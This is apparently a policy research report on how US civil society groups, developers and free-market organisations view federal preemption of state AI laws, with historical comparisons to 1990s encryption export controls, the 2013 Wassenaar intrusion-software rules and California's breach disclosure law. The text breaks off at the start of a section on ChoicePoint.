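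Developers' views on government approval have changed more than critics imply. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". When a White House adviser raised the idea of an "FDA for AI" in spring 2026, the industry objected and the administration dropped it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted CAISI to run the government's evaluations of new models. That position is compatible with outside testing but falls short of licensing. Anthropic's response to the June export order was part of a separate dispute over how the government used its powers.

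Developers may care more about who controls a safety test than about whether there is one. SB 53 lets each company set its own risk thresholds, and SB 315 lets it choose who checks them. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal agency would license auditors and could set minimum standards for safety plans. A developer that endorsed those provisions without asking for preemption of state laws in return would be accepting a rule it might fail to meet.

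## What civil society organisations have supported and opposed

The Great American AI Act would introduce federal audits of AI developers and, in exchange, block state laws about AI development for three years. In June 2026, very different civil society organisations told Congress to reject it. They agree less about what AI laws should do. Digital-rights organisations distrust government control of software, AI safety organisations want binding duties on the companies with the strongest models, and consumer, labour and child-safety organisations want companies held responsible for harm that is already happening. Free-market organisations disagree with all three and want Congress to override state laws.

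### Digital-rights organisations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes federal preemption of stronger state AI laws, whether through a defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order. But in May 2025, it said that it supports some AI bills and opposes others, and that many state proposals struggle to balance innovation and speech against consumer protection and equal opportunity. It objected to a ten-year freeze on state laws, arguing that the industry had changed so much in three years that nobody could guess what states would need to deal with in ten years.

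The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2025), also campaigned against the freeze. When President Trump tried to limit state laws by executive order that December, CDT's Travis Hall told the *New York Times* that only Congress, not the president, could preempt them, and that Congress should keep refusing to do so. Even someone who preferred federal rules could share his objection to the president's use of an order, because it is about procedure. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that the Great American AI Act could block state rules on privacy and discrimination as well as AI safety.

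A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave EFF a recent reason to distrust federal control. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which would have stopped government agencies and contractors from doing business with it. In a court brief, EFF and other groups argued that officials were violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous killing and domestic spying. A court issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the sanctions for now but doesn't settle the case.

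EFF opposed the export order in a June 2026 statement, but accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify "limited regulations" that were rational and evenhanded. It didn't specify which limits it would accept. A law that let officials restrict one company and leave its competitors alone would clearly fail this standard, but a licence with the same published criteria for everyone might meet it.

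### AI safety organisations

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control would need independent review before development. The stated reason is that humans must be able to override AI systems. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

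According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's backers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app. But they agreed only with the "spirit" of its 33 principles. The declaration doesn't name a reviewing body or define "highly autonomous", and some backers would probably have dropped out if it had.

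Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) welcomed reports that the White House planned to screen models before release. Brad Carson, the group's president, wrote it on 11 May, a month before the export order. He proposed covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train advanced models in the past year, or had $500 million in annual AI revenue. Reviewers would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

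Under Carson's plan, a developer would need a "greenlight for release" to qualify for federal contracts. A company that didn't want those contracts could ignore the test result, at least until Congress created an agency that could impose penalties. He also asked for incident reporting, because unauthorised users had got access to Anthropic's Mythos while the company was restricting it to selected partners, which a test before public release could not have prevented.

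Carson also wanted reviewers to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. This would address part of EFF's concern about retaliation, though it wouldn't stop a president from pressuring a different agency.

Encode, another AI safety group, has worked closely with child-safety organisations. It signed a letter defending state authority with Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others. The signers welcomed federal action to protect children and consumers but opposed reducing states' power to do the same. In 2025 Encode also praised a letter from 260 state lawmakers against the proposed freeze, citing scams aimed at older people and risks to patients. AI safety groups are usually associated with catastrophic risks, and addressing a wider range of harms makes it easier for them to find allies.

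### Consumer, labour and child-safety organisations

Demand Progress' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), had more than 100 signatories. They included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and several parents' groups. The digital-rights organisation Access Now and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed.

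Supporters of the draft say that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how they develop it. The signatories think this distinction would fail in practice. If a state forbids models from explaining how to build a bioweapon, the developer has to train its model to refuse, and the draft defines training as development. The developer could then argue that federal law overrides the state's rule. Even if the developer was wrong, a state attorney general with a small budget might not want to spend years in court proving it.

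This argument works well for rules on how a model behaves, but less well for some of the signatories' other examples. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky allow a self-driving car to operate only if it can stop safely when its system fails, so a state could plausibly defend the rule as one about deployment.

The signatories accept parts of the draft, describing federal rules on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general as "legitimate proposals" that Congress should consider without preemption. But they complain that the draft would not require any company to keep a dangerous product off the market. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch went further and called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." The claim about Big Tech is exaggerated, since the trade association NetChoice,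 whose members have included Google and Meta, objected to the draft's audits.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) also wants privacy and AI laws to include a private right of action, which would let consumers sue companies that harm them by breaking the law. Without one, consumers may have to hope that an attorney general takes up their case. SB 315, the Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, rules out such lawsuits.

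Many of the harms that worry these organisations have little to do with the most capable models. The signatories of the June letter cite work from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, to show that AI already produces biased results in hiring and medical care. A law limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not have covered those systems. Consumer groups therefore have reason to want liability for deployers and smaller developers, while AI safety groups can accept a high threshold.

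### The whistleblower coalition

On 2 December 2025, ten organisations and seven individuals wrote to Congress to oppose any federal preemption of state AI laws. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo among the signers.

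The signers argued that preemption would weaken protection for whistleblowers even if Congress left whistleblower laws alone. Suppose a state requires employers to tell job applicants when AI is used to assess them, and an engineer reports that her company hides this. Many state laws protect her because she is reporting a violation. If Congress cancels the disclosure rule, there is no longer a violation to report, and she could lose that protection. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks when nobody has broken a law, and the signers feared that preemption would remove this protection too.

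The coalition supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but refuses to accept it in exchange for preemption of state laws. Its argument is weaker here. According to Bullock, the bill would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not illegal. An engineer could therefore still report such a danger after the state laws were preempted. The coalition's better point is that an agency might then have no law to enforce, so the engineer would risk her career for a report that led to no action.

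Bullock, a lawyer who studies severe AI risks, is more willing to trade state laws for federal ones. He argues that only the federal government has the staff and expertise to run a serious auditing system, and that it should start building one before an emergency. By his own estimate, which is not based on a poll, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the Great American AI Act, or stay neutral, if it clearly replaced only the three state laws on the largest models. The signatories of the June letter, by contrast, want far stronger federal protections in every area where state laws would disappear.

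### Free-market organisations

In January 2026, 43 organisations signed a letter asking Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the letter on its website. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists all the signatories, which include the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Americans for Tax Reform and three technology trade associations, among them NetChoice. Stop Child Predators also signed, so child-safety groups are not unanimous on preemption.

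The signatories worried that a few states would in effect set rules for the whole country, and that startups couldn't afford to comply with many different laws. They said that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply while Congress worked on a national framework. But they didn't say how long the preemption should last, which state laws it should cover or what should replace them. Their point about startups is a poor argument against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its most demanding requirements. It is a more convincing argument against laws on hiring software or chatbots, which small companies may also have to follow.

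Writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Alvarez (2025) argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption as small ones. She noted that companies complaining about differing state laws had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have made the rules more uniform. She preferred the model of the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum but lets states go further.

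Some free-market advocates are open to a compromise. Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Congress could not preempt state AI laws without support from both parties. The Center for Data Innovation, which also wants a single national standard, welcomed the Great American AI Act's transparency duties and licensed auditors, according to *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026). The Center's position is therefore closer to that of OpenAI and Anthropic than to that of NetChoice.

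### Common ground with security practitioners

Digital-rights groups are the most obvious allies for security practitioners who want access to strong models. EFF cited the practitioners' June open letter in its statement on the export order. AI Village, which works on AI security and helped draft the letter, took a similar position to EFF's in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It accepted that governments have a right to regulate companies but asked for a more transparent process.

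AI safety, consumer and digital-rights groups support whistleblower protection, which some security practitioners need themselves. The whistleblower coalition wants the federal bill to cover reports of security vulnerabilities. The bill would then give some protection to an engineer who told the government that her company guards its model weights badly. A safe harbour for outside researchers wouldn't help her, because her main risk is losing her job.

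The groups also agree that someone other than the developer should check its models, but they don't all agree on who. Carson asked for independent research organisations and academics to help shape the government's review, and the signatories of the June letter supported rules for auditors. Auditors normally work with the developer's permission, which the independent researchers HackerOne wants to protect often lack. Neither letter asks for a safe harbour for these researchers. A law could require yearly audits and still let a developer close the account of a researcher who tests its models without permission.

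### Model restrictions, open weights and lawsuits

Security practitioners are more likely to clash with AI safety groups over limits on models. Carson supported the White House's focus on models' hacking abilities, which defenders also need. A quick review of a model might not hinder defenders much, especially if approved security teams could use the model during it. A long review would leave them with older tools while attackers used whatever foreign or stolen models they could get.

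Civil society organisations' principles have different implications for open-weight models. EFF has long opposed government limits on publishing non-classified software, which would seem to protect developers who want to publish their models' weights. The Future of Life Institute's declaration doesn't mention open weights, but it would require powerful AI systems to have an off switch. If that meant someone must be able to shut down every copy, the rule would effectively ban powerful open-weight models, because developers can't recall published weights.

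The declaration also opposes AI monopolies, and open weights are one of the few ways small companies can compete with closed-model developers. An AI safety group could therefore accept open weights for weaker models and oppose them for stronger ones.

Private lawsuits might set some security practitioners against consumer groups. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient illegal advice, a private right of action could let her sue the hospital directly, and its security chief might have to produce records of how the chatbot worked. But practitioners who favour liability for deployers, as Schneier does, would probably side with the patient.

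### Funding and influence

CDT receives money from many of the companies whose products it discusses. According to CDT's *Financials*, corporations provided 24% of its $10.5 million income in 2024. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. CDT says that its donors have no influence over its projects or priorities. Its record on preemption supports this, since it campaigned against the freeze on state laws a few months after Google and OpenAI asked the White House for relief from such laws. But this is only one issue, and donors could also affect which subjects an organisation has the staff to work on.

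EFF says no donor is big enough to have undue influence over it. In its *2025 Annual Report*, EFF thanks the Ford and Sloan foundations, along with companies such as DuckDuckGo and the security firm Corellium. None of the companies it names is a leading model developer.

AI safety groups depend on a smaller circle of donors with much more money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest donor in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. These are rough estimates, and much of the money pays for technical research rather than campaigning. In 2023, critics objected that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They feared that the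 fellows would steer lawmakers towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but Anthropic's executives also favour it. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's head, Alexander Berger, rejected the idea that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". He said philanthropy could pay for safety work before governments were ready to regulate, and that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. The Next Web objected that the money would still come from the same few companies, whether the companies, their founders or their employees gave it. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares might well prefer rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. But the ban on superintelligence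 that the Future of Life Institute wants would restrict Anthropic too.

During its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that had criticised its plans to become a for-profit company, because it had suspicions about their funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging questions about who paid them. Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people at Encode "actually care about this."

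Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, received a subpoena nearly identical to Encode's. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered, "man I wish". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI also demanded all his organisation's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. The company defended the subpoenas as a way to find conflicts of interest, but it didn't need that much correspondence to identify the organisation's funders.

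## Encryption export controls and the later rules on hacking tools

Several of the groups now arguing about AI first worked together in the 1990s, when the US government was trying to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. EFF and CDT campaigned alongside Microsoft, Apple and cryptographers such as Bruce Schneier, and by 2000 they had won almost everything they asked for. In 2013, human-rights organisations persuaded governments to control exports of hacking tools, and security practitioners found the new rules covered their own work.

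### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. Until 1996, the US government listed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell them abroad.

Ordinary businesses wanted encryption too, because in the 1980s they began to connect their computers and needed to protect the data sent between them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published public key cryptography, a method that lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, describe the dispute that followed. They worked for New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for strong encryption, so their account favours encryption's supporters,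 who won the dispute.

The export rules depended largely on key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would test them all in 18 minutes. For a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

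From 1992 the US government let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under lighter rules, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Exporting stronger products usually required a State Department licence, although banks could get such products for money transactions. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often couldn't get licences for strong products, so they made weaker versions for foreign customers. A company that couldn't afford to make two versions might sell the weak one to Americans as well.

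Free software was harder to control. In 1991 the computer scientist Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program for encrypting email and files. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but foreigners soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations but never charged him. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could send Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* abroad. Officials said he could export the book freely, but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

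### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a different way to deal with encryption: the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to encrypt phone calls strongly but let the police listen in. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. NIST would hold one half of each key and the Treasury the other, and they would release both halves to investigators with legal authority. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many devices containing it that it would become the standard.

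Clipper was a domestic proposal rather than an export control, but opposition to it brought the coalition together. NIST asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were positive. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking police access, and the proposal never recovered.

The administration then offered to let software companies export products with 64-bit keys if government-certified third parties held copies of the keys in escrow. This would have given the companies some of the foreign sales they wanted, but it would not have addressed the objections of people who opposed any government access.

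### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. To show that this distinction was absurd, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that could turn a suitable hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, his academic paper about it, or a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and the department then dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that his source code, the human-readable text of the program, was speech protected by the First Amendment.

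The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its report that May. Its committee concluded that the controls' main purposes were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials monitor and influence commercial products, since a company had to show them a product before exporting it. *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996), a mailing-list post by an opponent of the controls, reproduces the committee's recommendations. The committee recommended that no law ban any form of encryption inside the United States, but also that the government relax export controls progressively without eliminating them. This was more cautious than Kehl and colleagues suggest when they call the report's conclusions "overwhelmingly pro-encryption".

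In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. Commerce was normally more lenient. The National Research Council had noted that State could take as long as it liked over a licence and refuse it on very general grounds, whereas Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed specific reasons to refuse. Companies could also challenge Commerce's decisions in court. However, Commerce wrote special rules for encryption that left out many of these advantages, including the right to go to court.

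Those omissions mattered when Bernstein's case reached a federal appeals court. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), the judges ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. A prior restraint can be lawful if it has strict safeguards, but this one let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. It also set no deadline for a decision once an application reached the president.

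The government argued that code was different from other speech because it could operate a computer. The majority replied that speech that also does something is still protected. They limited their ruling to source code and expressed no view on the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did, so the decision never became binding precedent. Even if it had, it would not have ruled out a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals. Similarly, EFF's position on AI in 2026 is that it might accept limited and evenhanded regulation.

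By then the controls were losing support in Congress too. A bill to remove most of them had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without a licence, and in September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all restrictions on retail encryption. The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to most non-government customers abroad and let programmers publish encryption source code online. Restrictions remained on sales to sanctioned countries.

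### How the coalition worked

| Group | What it mainly wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer companies | To sell the same strong product everywhere | Lobbied Congress and publicised lost sales |
| Cryptographers and other security practitioners | To publish their research and build secure systems | Found flaws in government proposals and challenged the rules in court |
| Civil liberties organisations | Private communication and free speech | Ran petitions, brought experts together and made the constitutional case |
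| Intelligence and police agencies | To keep reading foreign and criminal communications | Designed Clipper and pressed the White House to keep controls |

The first three groups needed one another because a software company that complained about the Clipper chip could seem to care only about sales, and a civil liberties group that called escrow dangerous might not be able to show how it would fail. In 1997 CDT convened almost a dozen experts, including Diffie, Schneier and Blaze, who concluded that key escrow on the scale the police wanted would make systems less secure and much more expensive. The coalition could then tell legislators that the policy was bad for security as well as for business and privacy.

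A broad alliance of organisations filed briefs for Bernstein, including the ACLU, Human Rights Watch, the National Association of Manufacturers and the conservative Free Congress Foundation. The certification body now called ISC2 also filed in his support, and 24 years later its members overwhelmingly favoured regulating AI. Supporting regulation in general is compatible with opposing an export control.

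Some of the coalition's evidence came from interested parties. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that encryption controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The estimate is more useful as a record of the coalition's argument than as a measure of the cost, because the institute was one of the organisations supporting Bernstein and the top of its range is almost three times the bottom.

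The alliance came under strain when the government offered something to only some of its members. AT&T joined other companies in criticising the Clipper plan but agreed to put the chip in its new encrypted phone. The Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy activists, planned a boycott in response. Blaze, an AT&T employee, then found the flaw that discredited the chip. Cryptographers were divided too. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University led an expert review that found Clipper's secret algorithm strong, and she defended key escrow as a compromise between privacy and public safety.

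The 1998 reforms could also have divided the coalition, since they relaxed the rules most for products used in finance and health care. A company that sold encryption to banks had much less reason to object afterwards. The next year, an official advisory committee observed that recent reforms had neglected individuals, who relied on mass-market software.

The companies kept campaigning, but this doesn't show that they had adopted the civil liberties groups' principles. A company like Microsoft sold the same programs to banks, shops and households, so an exemption for banks didn't solve its problem, and it still needed nearly the same rule change that EFF wanted. An exemption covering all of a company's customers would have better tested its loyalty to the coalition.

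### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first select a method of encryption. In the 1990s, programmers included the weak "export-grade" methods that export law required among the options, so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers. Many systems still contained these options in 2015, 15 years after exporters had stopped needing them.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack by someone who can intercept the connection between a browser and a website. The attacker interferes with the opening exchange so that the connection uses an export-grade key. This was a 512-bit public key, the longest the State Department had allowed for this purpose in lightly controlled software. A 512-bit public key is much weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, which is far easier than trying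 every combination. By 2015 this took a few hours, and the attacker could then read passwords or other private information.

FREAK affected connections between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. In May researchers announced Logjam, which used a different weakness to downgrade connections to export-grade keys.

Kehl and colleagues call these attacks a direct result of the decision to have separate domestic and export versions of encryption. This is a fair account of where the weak keys came from, but software companies could have removed them at any time after 2000. The attacks are better evidence that a control can leave behind weaknesses that nobody thinks to remove. Those weaknesses also exposed people who had no part in the 1990s dispute, including Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

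### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists discovered that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to several repressive governments. One product, FinFisher, secretly took over a target's computer or phone. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), it was allegedly used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including some belonging to human-rights lawyers and politicians.

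Privacy International pressed the British government to restrict such exports. In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, to add "intrusion software" to their control list. In an open letter published by Human Rights Watch (2014), a coalition asked the members for further controls on surveillance technology.

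Privacy International opposed export controls on encryption in the 1990s but later supported them on spyware. Its aim had not changed, since it thought that strong encryption protected people from surveillance and that spyware exposed them to it. An organisation with a firm principle can therefore support one export control and oppose another, whereas a software company that only wants fewer restrictions on its sales would probably oppose both.

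The definition of intrusion software caused the trouble. It covered software that evades a computer's monitoring or protection and then either takes data or makes a program carry out someone else's instructions. Spyware does this, but so does an exploit that a security tester writes to show a client that its network is vulnerable. The main difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed, which the definition didn't address.

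The negotiators had tried to avoid this problem by controlling the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, rather than the software itself. But they also controlled "technology" for developing it, which could include a researcher's notes on how to exploit a flaw. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that the controls implicitly involved vulnerabilities and exploits, which governments had not previously regulated in this way.

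### Why security researchers objected

The US Commerce Department made the problem worse in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal explicitly covered products for testing networks and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The department would normally refuse licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The proposal would also withdraw an exemption for mass-market software.

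Google employees Martin and Willis (2015) wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. An engineer in California could have needed one to email a colleague in Switzerland about a flaw, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the next room. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who could fix it.

Independent practitioners also objected. Bratus (2015), an academic security researcher at Dartmouth, told the department that the wording was vague and would directly affect his research. The trade publication Virus Bulletin was most concerned that the controls could obstruct vulnerability disclosure and the takedown of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers (*Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2017).

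The encryption dispute probably made practitioners more suspicious. New America's *Export Controls and Open Source Software* (2013) had already observed that the dispute shaped many software engineers' views of export controls. When Zetter (2015) covered the proposal in *Wired*, critics were comparing it to the controls of the 1990s.

Privacy International thought much of the alarm was mistaken. Officials had told it that they did not intend to control exploits and that researchers could still report vulnerabilities without a licence. But it admitted that the draft lacked clear protection for research. Researchers risked penalties for breaking export law, so they would have been unwise to rely on what officials had told a campaign group, particularly when the published text suggested the opposite.

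Much of the problem came from the American draft of the controls. EFF pointed out that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting. But according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Symantec, FireEye and other security vendors also objected to the international definition, which they said covered ordinary defensive products.

### Civil society and the renegotiation

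The proposal made civil society organisations weigh the interests of spyware victims against those of security researchers, who were often their allies. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), EFF, CDT, Human Rights Watch, two other organisations and the computer scientist Collin Anderson asked for a narrower rule. They wanted to exempt mass-market security software and to control technology for developing intrusion software only when the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or policing. They still believed that well-designed export controls could be "a valuable tool" against abusive surveillance.

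Human-rights groups and practitioners agreed that the 2015 draft was bad, but not on what should replace it. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft after receiving almost 300 comments, and in March 2016 it said that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls altogether. Removing them would have solved the researchers' problem but eliminated the rule that human-rights groups had asked for.

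The other Wassenaar members did not agree to remove or narrow the controls that year. The American delegation returned in 2017 with support from BSA (2017), a software industry group, and the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, was one of two outside security experts who had helped the delegation since June 2016. She wrote in The Hill (*Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*) that the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry, a fast-spreading worm, by days or weeks while defenders waited for permission to share information.

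In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also exempted ordinary software updates and limited one control to tools that command and control intrusion software. Moussouris called the result progress rather than perfection. Hinck thought it was unclear whether the new text protected legitimate tools with other uses.

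The American version took effect in March 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) allows exports to most countries without an individual licence, with tighter limits on some government customers. This permission doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's authorisation. This condition takes account of consent, which the original definition ignored.

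The bureau calculated that 120 of the 980 shipments in existing product categories in 2020 would have needed a licence under the new rule. Google alone had feared needing far more, but the figures are not directly comparable because the bureau's left out the new categories for intrusion software and Google's included emails and conversations as well as products.

The dispute over hacking tools was easier to settle than the one over encryption because better wording could satisfy both sides, at least in part. Human-rights groups did not want to stop researchers from reporting bugs, and most researchers did not need to sell spyware to dictators. In the 1990s, intelligence agencies wanted to limit the same strong encryption that software companies wanted to sell, so no definition could have satisfied everyone.

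### Do export controls on software always fail?

People who argue that governments can't control software usually cite encryption. PGP spread abroad despite the export controls, and other countries developed their own products. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products. On average, the products were about as good as American ones.

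The National Research Council found that officials were trying to delay the spread of strong encryption, and that senior intelligence officials knew they would eventually lose. As a delaying measure, the controls had some success. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Congress that criminals and terrorists could get the strongest encryption, but that law-abiding people around the world still lacked it in mass-market products. He meant this as a criticism, and it is a strong one, but it is also evidence from an opponent of the policy that the controls slowed the spread of encryption.

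Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what intelligence agencies learned from the communications of people still using weak encryption. The agencies keep most of that secret, so the public can't weigh the benefit. It can see some of the harms, such as FREAK, and it knows that the people governments feared most were the least likely to rely on a weak product.

The evidence on spyware is also mixed. Privacy International claimed in 2015 that export controls had been effective at stopping sales to the most repressive governments. It reported that the Italian vendor Hacking Team said it was complying with the new European rules, and that German officials had received licence applications. This shows that vendors were applying for licences, but it doesn't show how often governments refused them. Privacy International had also campaigned for the controls, so it had reason to judge them favourably.

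Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* reports that Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, applied to export from Switzerland in September 2013 in search of less scrutiny. Investigations in Britain and Germany had evidently become inconvenient for Gamma, but a vendor can escape a national control by moving to another country. Hinck adds that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the EU adopted the Wassenaar controls. The controls probably constrained some vendors without stopping the trade.

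There is still good reason to expect export controls to work better on spyware than on PGP. Collin Anderson and the organisations that signed the 2015 comments pointed out that spyware is expensive, has few customers and depends on the vendor's continued support. A government can threaten to punish the vendor, and a customer who loses the vendor's support may soon find that the product no longer works. Zimmermann's users needed nothing more from him once they had a copy of PGP. By this reasoning, export controls should have more effect on an AI model that runs on its developer's servers than on one whose weights anyone can download.

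## Breach disclosure laws and incident reporting

A breach disclosure law requires a company to tell people when its security fails but, unlike an export control, doesn't limit whom the company may supply. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. Their results matter for AI because SB 53 and similar laws now require developers to report serious failures too.

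### How SB 1386 worked

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), or SB 1386, took effect in July 2003 and covered state agencies and any business operating in California that held computerised personal information. If an intruder copied a shop's list of customers' names, card numbers and security codes, the shop had to tell every Californian on the list without unreasonable delay. It could wait if the police thought a notice would obstruct their investigation. If the shop was only storing the list for another company, it had to tell that company, as CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386* explains.

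The law applied only to unencrypted data, so a company could avoid the duty to disclose breaches by encrypting its records. It set no technical standards. Customers could sue a company that broke the law, and legislators expected bad publicity to provide much of the remaining incentive to protect data. The law was an attempt to fix the problem Anderson had described the year before, in which the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when the system fails.

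*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reports that Joe Simitian, a state legislator who worked on the bill, later attributed its passage to a series of accidents, including a spelling error and a newspaper story, and to the personal experiences of the 120 legislators. In April 2002 an intruder had broken into a payroll database that held the details of about 265,000 state employees, including the legislators.

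Privacy groups supported the bill, while financial companies worried about its cost. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, told Senator Steve Peace, who wrote the bill, that the bill was vague and too broad. The institute predicted that it would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing or preventing identity theft.

### ChoicePoint and the spread to other states

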